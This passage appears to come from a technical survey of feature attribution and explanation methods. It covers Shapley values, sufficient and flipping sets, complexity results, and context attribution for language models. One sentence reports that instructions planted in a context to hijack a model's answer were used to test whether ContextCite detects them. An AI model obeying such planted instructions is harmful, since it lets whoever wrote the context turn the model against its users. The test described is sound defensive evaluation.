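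The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the scores on ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and measured how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature raised the output on average and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

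This is strong evidence against a common way of using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's result. Values near zero do not support that conclusion. But the experiments do not show that the scores fail to measure what they are defined to measure, which is how far each feature moves the estimate from the average output to the actual one. The loan applicant's score of −0.3 correctly shows that her income puts her below the average applicant, even though earning more would help her.

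We can get around the theorem in several ways. If the network is linear, the scores correctly identify the effect of each feature. If we want to know only about extremely small changes, the gradient is enough, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. And we can always run the network on many changed inputs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing ten pixels by 5 per cent can shift the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features we change together, so this works for a watermark of ten pixels but not for a whole photograph.

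*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Retraining can then produce networks that predict equally well but rely on different features. A ranking that stays the same across these networks must either misdescribe some of them or leave some features unranked. The paper includes a four-line proof and a computer check of it. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more troubling for someone with a single network, because it requires neither retraining nor correlated features.

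### Scores that conflict with the sets

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their collaborators have argued since 2023 that Shapley values are the wrong measure of importance even when we calculate them exactly. Their simplest example, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), has two inputs and a numerical output.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
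|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the input (1,1), changing x₁ changes the output, while changing x₂ has no effect. x₁ alone is a minimal flipping set and a minimal sufficient set. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ has a value of 1/4. Learning x₁ first raises the estimate from the average output of 3/4 to 1, but learning it after x₂ lowers the estimate from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes average to 0.

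The same thing can happen when a classifier has the same flipping and sufficient sets as our running example. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers, with its features relabelled, outputs *a* if *b* is 1 and *c* if *b* is 0. For (1,1,1), its minimal flipping sets are {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, and its minimal sufficient sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. But if all inputs are equally likely, its Shapley values are 3/8 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 1/8 for *c*, whereas the small classifier gave *b* and *c* equal scores. Shapley values therefore depend on a classifier's outputs for other inputs, even when all the sets for the present input are the same.

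The opposite mismatch occurs when a feature has a nonzero score but is in none of the minimal sets. Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature irrelevant, but we call it "idle" here because it may well be statistically relevant. For example, as we saw earlier, *a* is idle for (1,0,0) but has a score of 5/24.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a case in which the idle feature even has the largest score. Their classifier has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when the first is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three features flips the output, and holding all three at 0 keeps it at 0 whatever the value of the first, so the first feature is idle. Its Shapley value is 0.172, while each of the others has −0.120.

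They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The first column of figures below counts a function if the problem occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. The second gives the share of all individual cases in which it occurs.

| Problem | Functions | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An idle feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An idle feature outranks one that is not idle | 61.7% | 10.0% |
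| A feature that is not idle has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An idle feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The second column is less alarming, especially for the serious mistakes in the last three rows. It is also unclear how far either column applies to trained networks, since most of these functions follow no pattern that anyone would train a network to learn. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the complaint about small examples by citing the number of counterexamples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that idle features can outrank others for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. These two results show that the problem is not confined to tiny classifiers,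 but they don't establish how often it occurs in practice.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that a nonzero score for an idle feature is not a mistake. In the four-feature example, the first feature's value of 0 makes an output of 1 more likely, and its positive score reflects this. The output was 0 in spite of that feature. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this appeal to the score's sign, arguing that the feature plays no part in either fixing the output at 0 or changing it. They are right if we want to know what fixed this output, but the defender is right, and Salmon would agree, if we want to know which features changed its probability.

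Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the rule that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero. The rule concerns effects on the estimate v, but a user is likely to think it also covers a feature that cannot affect her own result. The counterexamples show that such a feature can get a nonzero score.

Huang and Marques-Silva have since narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the fault to the choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops scores based on a different v. This v gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula then measures how often adding a feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

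| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, (1,1,1) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Classifier that copies *a* or *c*, (1,1,1) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Small classifier, (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows now agree, as the sets do, and the idle feature in the last row gets zero. Because the minimal flipping sets determine the sufficient sets, these scores are also consistent with the counterfactual account. However, they give a set no credit for making an output more probable without making it certain. A set of 99 image features that fixes the output in all but one case in a million still has the value 0. Calculating the scores exactly also requires knowing which sets are sufficient, which is hard to establish for a large network.

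## Choice of features, redundancy and computing cost

The small classifier has three features, so we can find all its flipping and sufficient sets by hand. An image network may have 150,000 inputs, and even a correct list of them is hard to use, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing to a reader. Someone has to group the pixels into larger units first, and the grouping affects what is on the list.

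### Grouping the pixels

Suppose the small classifier's inputs are three pixels in a row, each black (0) or white (1). All three are white, so the output is 1. We can treat the pixels separately or join two of them into a region, which changes if any of its pixels changes. The Shapley values assume that all eight pictures are equally likely.

| Units | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley values |
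|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*} and {*b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 |
| *ab*, *c* | {*ab*} | {*ab*} | 9/16, 1/16 |
| *a*, *bc* | {*a*} and {*bc*} | {*a*, *bc*} | 7/16, 3/16 |

All three rows describe the same classifier. If we join *a* and *b*, *c* no longer belongs to either kind of set, because the region *ab* alone fixes the output. If we join *b* and *c*, *c* becomes part of a region that alone can flip the output. The region *bc* also scores 3/16, more than the combined 1/6 that *b* and *c* get as separate pixels.

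LIME usually works with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that a program groups by colour. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried four such programs on biological images and found that the regions marked as relevant varied strongly with the program used. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that a superpixel can contain parts of different objects, and recommends asking someone who knows the subject to help choose the regions. Choosing regions this way makes the list of relevant regions easier to read, but it also builds in that person's guess about what the network might be using.

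Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much the choice matters for a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as letters and invoices. They ran LIME with two kinds of superpixel, with boxes around the printed text, and with plain grids. LIME uses random samples, so its rankings can vary between runs on the same page. The first column of figures shows how well those rankings agreed (1 is perfect). The other two columns give the network's average confidence as they revealed regions on a black page, or blacked them out, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking gives high confidence in the first test and low confidence in the second.

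| Units | Agreement between runs | Revealing regions | Removing regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The text boxes also showed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this document collection. LIME often missed this when it used superpixels.

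Some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer units, which leaves LIME fewer coefficients to estimate. The 4 × 4 grid gave the most repeatable rankings, even though it ignores the layout of the page. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the rankings much less repeatable. Text boxes alone leave out the rest of the page, so a stain or a ruled line could never appear in the ranking.

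Features can also be concepts instead of image regions. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compute both sufficient and flipping sets of concepts. They use CLIP, an image-and-text model, to turn each word in a vocabulary into a direction in the network's internal representation of an image, then erase some of these directions and check whether the output changes. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was sufficient, so the network still output "ship" with every other concept erased. Erasing "bay" and "countryside" together flipped the output.

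A reader can understand such a list, but it depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. The researchers picked vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, and the method of erasing a concept also affects the results. For one network's correctly classified pictures of cars, the same search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per picture with one erasure method and 92 with another. The meaning of "harbour" on the list is also unclear. The network may recognise ships by their surroundings, or the direction for "harbour" may partly represent ships.

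### Many sufficient sets for one output

Those counts illustrate a second problem, redundancy. Canizales and colleagues also studied satellite images of lakes that a network had misclassified as pasture. With a vocabulary of 200 concepts, they found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sufficient sets per image. A method that returns only one of these sets gives a correct answer but leaves out thousands of equally correct ones.

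The best-known experiments on this kind of redundancy use a method from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). It looks for a small set of features that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen level when we mask all the others. For an image, the search replaces one pixel at a time with the average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement reduces confidence least. After finding a sufficient set, it can set those features aside and search the rest for another, as *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) explains.

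In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the search to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the last 5 per cent of the pixels in each picture, about 51 out of 1,024, and masked the rest. The table gives the share of test pictures that each network classified correctly. The last column is for new networks trained using only the chosen pixels.

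| Network | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | New network, chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy and were slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify such pictures were right only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

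The results were similar on ImageNet. The network Inception v3 stayed at least 90 per cent confident with an average of 9 per cent of the pixels. For a picture of a pizza, these pixels came mostly from the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels carry real statistical patterns, since new networks trained on them could classify new pictures. This conclusion may be too strong. The search chose the pixels to support the first network's prediction, so their positions could reveal the class, as they did with the one-pixel selector of Jethani and colleagues. A new network could then learn from the positions instead of the colours. The sets are also sufficient only in a weak sense, because they preserve the output when the other pixels have the average colour, but not necessarily when those pixels take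 other values.

Carter and colleagues masked pictures so that only the pixels chosen for one ResNet18 network remained. That network classified 94.8 per cent of the masked pictures correctly, but a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start classified only 25.8 per cent correctly. Each list is therefore specific to one set of weights. Even for a single network, a faster version of the search chose different pixels, more of them near the edges of the picture, and its sets were also sufficient. So if a pixel is missing from a list, we can't infer that the network doesn't use it.

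Larger units reduce the redundancy but don't remove it. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet picture into 49 square patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence with the rest blacked out or blurred. About 80 per cent of the pictures had such a set with ten patches or fewer. For a photograph of a goldfinch, three different sets each met the 90 per cent threshold.

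Their widest search found two or more regions with no patch in common for about 18 per cent of the pictures. If two regions could share one patch, the figure rose to about 31 per cent. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the search tried only a small share of the possible combinations.

Separate sufficient sets also affect the counterfactual list. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that every flipping set shares a feature with every sufficient set. If three strictly sufficient regions have no patch in common, any change that flips the output must alter at least one patch in each, so no single patch is a but-for cause.

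One remedy is to show people several sets at once. Shitole and colleagues drew diagrams showing an image's sufficient regions and how much the network's confidence drops when one or two patches are missing. Participants then predicted how the network would respond to partly covered images. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the diagrams raised their accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent, while ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference.

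If there were thousands of minimal sufficient sets, we would need a summary instead, such as the number of these sets that contain each feature. But *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that this number is hard to compute even for decision trees, which are usually much easier to analyse than networks.

### How hard the searches are

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) determines how hard several such questions are to answer for networks with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means that an algorithm can always answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The other entries are standard classes of harder problems.

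| Question | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Can we flip the output by changing at most *k* features? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set sufficient? | Fast | coNP-complete |
| If we fix these features, how many of the possible inputs get the output 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

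The small classifier is a single unit, so we can rank its features by how much each supports the output. For (1,1,1), *a* comes first with 0.4, and *b* and *c* tie with 0.1 each. To find the smallest flip, we change features from the top of the ranking until the output flips, which takes only *a*. To find a smallest sufficient set, we fix features in the same order until the output can no longer change, which takes *a* and either *b* or *c*.

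With hidden layers, no such ranking is available in general. A ReLU unit can compute "not x" as ReLU(1 − x) and "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1), so a network can encode any logical puzzle. Suppose each input is 1 if a particular street corner has a camera, and the output is 1 if every street has a camera on at least one end. With no cameras, the output is 0, and the smallest change that flips it is to add the fewest cameras that cover every street. Finding this number is an NP-complete problem.

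A correct "yes" answer to an NP problem is easy to check, even though the problem may be hard to solve. If someone claims that changing five particular features flips the output, we can check by running the network once on the changed input.

We can't check a claim about a sufficient set in this way. If the claim is that 50 of an image's 784 black-or-white pixels fix the output, the other 734 pixels can take 2⁷³⁴ combinations of values, and a single combination that flips the output would refute it. Finding a smallest sufficient set therefore involves one search inside another, because for each candidate set we must check that no combination flips the output. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, which means that choosing the set would still be an NP problem even if we had a machine that instantly answered any NP question.

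The version closest to statistical relevance asks for a set that makes the output probable rather than certain. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant for the input x if

P(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where y is a random input and all inputs are equally likely. For the small classifier at (1,1,1), the set {*a*} is δ-relevant for any δ up to 3/4, and {*a*, *b*} is δ-relevant even for δ = 1.

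Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features exists is complete for the class NP^PP, for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Complexity theorists generally believe that this is harder than the same problem for strict sufficiency. A single case in which the output flips refutes a claim of strict sufficiency. To decide whether the output stays the same in at least 90 per cent of cases, we have to know how many cases flip it, and counting solutions is generally harder than finding one.

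In practice, though, the probabilistic claim is easier to check, because we can sample. Wäldchen and colleagues give a formula for the number of random inputs needed if we ignore borderline cases. For example, 220 runs of the network are enough to distinguish a probability of at least 0.9 from one below 0.8 with at most a one-in-three chance of error, regardless of the number of features. More runs make an error less likely. But no amount of ordinary sampling can prove that a set of 50 pixels is strictly sufficient.

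Sampling makes it easy to test a given set of features, but we still have to choose which sets to test. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set that is roughly as small as possible. With *d* features, selecting all of them gives a set at most *d* times as large as necessary, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of *d*^(1−α) for any α above zero. This result holds even if we ignore borderline cases.

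Complexity theorists strongly believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. Barceló and colleagues also show that, if a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse, finding the smallest flip is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, at least when the weights have few digits. That assumption is also unproven.

All of these results concern the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues note that people routinely solve many problems that are NP-hard in general, and *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) presents a practical method for finding small, nearly sufficient sets. Such a method may work well on an ordinary image, but it can't rule out a much smaller set.

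### Lists with a guarantee

A minimal set, from which we can't remove any feature, is easier to find than the smallest set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure. We start with all the features, free one, and check whether the rest still fix the output. If they do, we leave it free, and if not, we put it back. For (1,1,1), we have to put *a* back, we can free *b*, and then we have to keep *c*, which gives {*a*, *c*}. If we try *c* before *b*, we get {*a*, *b*}. Which of the redundant features we report therefore depends on the order in which we test them.

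Finding such a set takes only one check per feature, but each check is a coNP-complete problem. Researchers use programs called verifiers to try to prove that a network's output stays the same for every input in some range. To make this feasible, they usually let each pixel outside the set change only slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting set therefore guarantees that small changes to the other pixels won't change the output, though large ones might.

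*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the process by freeing many pixels at once. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the score towards another class, then frees a group of pixels if their limits together are too small to flip the output. With fewer pixels left, it can calculate tighter limits and free more. The final set is certain to be sufficient within the chosen range, but it may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could remove.

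For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, FAME needed 7 seconds on average to find a set of 322 pixels, while VeriX+, the leading earlier method, needed 185 seconds and returned 338. For a simpler traffic-sign network, FAME was about ten times faster, but its sets were larger (333 pixels against 313). FAME also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on CIFAR-10.

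In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested a method called FaVeX on networks of very different sizes. The table shows their results for images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The second column gives the number of ReLU units, which largely determines how hard a network is to verify. A pixel is undecided if the verifier ran out of time before it could prove the pixel safe to free or find a flip.

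| Network | ReLU units | Allowed change | Pixels in the set | Undecided pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not given | 21 seconds |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not given | 48 seconds |
| CNN-3 | 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-7 | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images, and the set covers more than half of each one. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same design took 109 minutes per image. De Palma and colleagues saved time by setting undecided pixels aside and letting them vary in later checks. Under the usual rule, which keeps every undecided pixel fixed, the digits took four hours per image and the photographs seven. The verifier found no flips under that rule, so every pixel in those sets was included only because the verifier ran out of time.

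The two larger networks were also favourable cases, because their training had made them resistant to small changes. CNN-7 has 17 million weights, about 1/400 as many as the 7-billion-weight language model that Conklin and colleagues studied.

Reducing the number of checks does not necessarily solve the problem. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) presents a method that needs one check per explanation instead of one per feature, so it scales better to large inputs. But its running time grows faster with network depth than that of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+.

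Another approach is to build a network that is easier to explain. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the output depends on the sum of their results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find provably sufficient sets with far fewer checks, each on one of the small networks. The number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The paper acknowledges that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Its shortcut also doesn't work for an ordinary deep network, which mixes its features from the first layer on.

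## Words in a prompt that drive a language model's answer

For a language model, the input features are the words or sentences of the prompt. Most of the networks discussed so far always give the same output for the same input, but a language model can usually give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling step picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

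### Explaining a random choice

Suppose a prompt contains a few sentences about a company and asks whether it made a profit. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. If we delete one of the sentences, S, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7.

Salmon's model suits this case well. In a reference class where half the prompts contain S and the other half are the same prompt without it, the prior probability of "yes" is 0.45. Learning that S is present raises it to 0.6, so S is relevant to a "yes". It is equally relevant to a "no", whose probability falls from 0.55 to 0.4. Salmon would explain either answer with the same figures, and would explain the less likely one just as fully. We also know these probabilities exactly, whereas doctors must estimate recovery rates from samples of patients.

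Unlike Hempel, Salmon did not require an explanation to make the outcome probable. If a response has 50 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9 when the model picked it, the whole response had a probability of about half a per cent. Hempel's requirement would therefore leave almost every long response unexplained.

This randomness differs from that of a decaying atom because computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows both the prompt and the seed can work out the answer in advance, so the seed divides the class further, into cases where "yes" is certain and cases where "no" is certain. We can leave the seed out of a list of driving inputs because it isn't part of the prompt, but we have to consider it when we ask what the answer would have been without S.

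### Fresh draws and fixed draws

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that researchers often conflate two questions. The first is what the model does after a change, which we answer by sampling new text. The second is what a particular text would have been if the change had been in place when the model produced it, which we can answer only by keeping the random draw fixed.

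In the company example, suppose the sampler draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if *u* is below the probability of "yes". If the answer was "yes", *u* was below 0.6. Without S, the answer would stay "yes" only if *u* was below 0.3, which is true of half the draws below 0.6. If the answer was "no", *u* was at least 0.6, and the answer would have been "no" without S as well.

| Actual answer | Without S, fresh draw | Without S, same draw |
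|---|---|---|
| "yes" | "yes" 30%, "no" 70% | "yes" 50%, "no" 50% |
| "no" | "yes" 30%, "no" 70% | "no" 100% |

If we hold the draw fixed, S has an even chance of being a but-for cause of a "yes" and is never a but-for cause of a "no", but it is statistically relevant to both answers. The two accounts gave different results in the same way for *a* = 1 in the small classifier, whose output for (1,0,0) was 0 despite *a*.

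A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe the sampling step in another way, known as the Gumbel-max trick. Every token gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus random noise from a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and the token with the highest score wins. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. If someone hands us a finished text without the noise behind it, we can recover noise that would have produced it:

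- For each position, draw a winning score for the token that actually appears there.
- Draw scores for all the other tokens, on the condition that they are lower.
- Subtract the logarithms of the probabilities, which leaves only the noise.
- Make the change, compute the new probabilities, add the same noise and see which tokens win.

Gumbel noise gives the same results as the single number *u* when there are two tokens, but its results can differ when there are three. Suppose a model describes a share price as "up", "flat" or "down" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and deleting a sentence from the prompt changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The original answer was "flat". If the sampler uses *u* and places the words in this order on a scale from 0 to 1, "flat" covers 0.4 to 0.7 before the deletion and 0.2 to 0.5 after it. The overlap, from 0.4 to 0.5, is a third of the original range, so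 the answer stays "flat" with probability 1/3. With Gumbel noise, the probability is 5/6.

Both samplers give every word the right probability for every prompt, so no number of runs with fresh draws would show which figure to believe. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this. They chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and because models of human choice have long used it. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) develops alternatives. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Position*, a paper mainly about a model's internal activity, that nobody can verify most claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt. This seems too pessimistic for changes to the prompt, at least for a company that runs its own model. If the company has recorded the seed and knows how its sampler works, it can run the edited prompt with the original draws, without assuming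 anything about the noise. For everyone else, fresh sampling is the safer reading.

Fixed draws also become less useful as a text gets longer. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise behind 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new sentences mentioned Rome as its location. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Some of this may be a side effect of the edit, but each changed word also alters the probabilities of all later words. An edited prompt would cause similar drift. If the new response has one extra word near the start, every later draw also applies to a different place in the sentence. The method is therefore more informative about a one-word answer than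 about a long essay, although *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies a version of it to students' writing.

### Removing parts of the context

We can avoid sampling altogether by keeping the original response and measuring how probable it would have been after a different prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, did this for models that answer questions about documents. They call the task context attribution. The context is the material supplied with the question, and its parts, usually sentences, are the features. ContextCite works as follows:

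- Make a number of shortened contexts, deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
- For each shortened context, run the model and record the probability *p* of the original response.
- Convert this to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
- Fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which sentences are present, using a technique that sets most coefficients to zero.
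- Report each sentence's coefficient as its score.

Deleting sentences from a prompt and measuring how the probability of the answer changes is similar to masking pixels in LIME. This method combines the statistical relevance and counterfactual accounts, since it measures changes in probability, as Salmon would, but produces them by intervention. Deleting a sentence also tends to leave fairly ordinary text, so off-distribution inputs are probably less of a problem than when we black out half a photograph.

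The method needs few runs because a statement in a response usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica, although we can't normally estimate 98 coefficients from 32 measurements. The statement depended on two sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

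Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting new random groups of sentences, adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and checking whether the response was more probable when the total was higher. The rank correlation between total and probability is 1 if the deletions fall in the same order on both measures. They also added instructions to the context that were meant to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite gave this planted text the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time.

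A sentence can score highly without supporting the response. If the model made a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. Someone checking the claim would want to see the sentence because it led to the error, but would be wrong to treat it as a citation.

The scores also depend on the exact wording of the response. If the original response is "No, it made a loss" and deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to write "It lost money" instead, the probability of the original response falls, although the answer is the same.

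### Fewer runs or more interactions

Suppose the context states the same fact in two sentences, and the response is likely as long as at least one of them remains. If 1 means likely and 0 means unlikely, a linear formula like ContextCite's gives each sentence a coefficient of 1/2. But deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the value from 1 to 0. As with *b* and *c* in the small classifier at (1,1,1), separate scores can't show that the two sentences are substitutes.

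Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" turns a positive judgement into a negative one. A method that scores single words gives both "never" and "fails" positive scores, but the judgement is positive because the two words appear together. Their method, also called SPEX, looks for a small number of groups of words, mostly of up to five, whose joint presence or absence explains the output. It masks words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. This lets it handle about a thousand features without checking every possible group, and it predicted the effects of masking up to about 20 per cent better than methods that score features separately.

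The drawback is that an input with 100 features needs about 20,000 runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this number about tenfold. They noticed that when three words matter as a group, pairs and single words from that group usually matter too. Decision trees detect such patterns well because they split on one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs and identifies the important groups from the trees. It predicted the model's outputs roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear formula fitted to the same runs. The linear formula stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that it was limited by missing interactions rather than by too little data.

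Other researchers have kept the separate scores and tried to reduce the computation they require. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting each part of the context, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the weights that a language model's many components called attention heads assign to earlier tokens when computing the next one. A simple average of these weights is an unreliable guide to what matters, so their method, AT2, learns how much to count each head by comparing its weights with the results of real deletions. This learning takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from ContextCite's approach.

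The most recent result is mathematical. To measure the effect of deleting each of *n* tokens, the obvious procedure needs *n* runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that, for an error proportional to ε, about

√log(1/ε) / ε

runs are enough, up to a constant factor, however long the prompt is. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, and a prompt can easily have 100,000 tokens. They treat each deletion as a dial that hides a token gradually. From the full prompt, they turn all the dials slightly in random directions, measure how the output and its rates of change respond, and extrapolate to the point where one token is completely hidden. They also proved that no method of this general kind can do better by more than a constant factor.

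The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which roughly means that the output responds smoothly to the dials, without strong effects from complicated combinations. There is little evidence so far that real models satisfy it. In the only experiment, a model with a billion weights answered a question about 12 short news items. The measurements were consistent with stability only after the researchers had dealt separately with the item that contained the answer, and they describe the test as a proof of concept. The method also needs the model's internal rates of change, so customers who see only the model's outputs can't use it.

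| Method | Runs of the model | Groups of features |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 per response | No |
| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 features | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth of SPEX's | Yes |
| AT2 | About 64,000 once, then less than one per response | No |
| Liaw and colleagues | Depends on the accuracy wanted, not on prompt length | No |

However cheap they are, exact results for single deletions would still miss a fact that the prompt contains twice.

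Explaining one model with another can also be misleading. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how models' answers to yes-or-no questions change when a sentence or word is deleted from the prompt. For every pair of models, the effects of deletions agreed less than the answers did. The median agreement on effects was 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for single words. Two models may thus give the same answer because of different parts of the prompt, so a list of the words that drive an open model's answer is weak evidence about what drives a closed model's.

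In some long conversations, a model's input includes its own earlier messages and the results of its actions, so the immediate source of a statement may be something the model wrote itself. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each statement to its sources, then those sources to theirs, and so on. With ContextCite as the scoring method, this repeated tracing did better than a single step for every model tested, but each scoring call required 64 model runs over the conversation.

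### When the model already knows the answer

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests four methods on models with 8 to 32 billion weights. On three standard collections of documents, the correlation between predicted and actual effects of deletions was 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite and 0.75 to 0.94 for AttriBoT. The other two methods scored lower. These correlations are high for a linear formula, though Trinh and colleagues note that the test favours ContextCite, which learns from random deletions of the same kind.

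They then tested the case where a model has already learned a document's contents. They trained each model further on a set of computer security texts and gave it questions with six passages, three from those texts and three from others. After the extra training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a similar method called TracLLM tended to fall. The rankings also changed, and their agreement with the earlier rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

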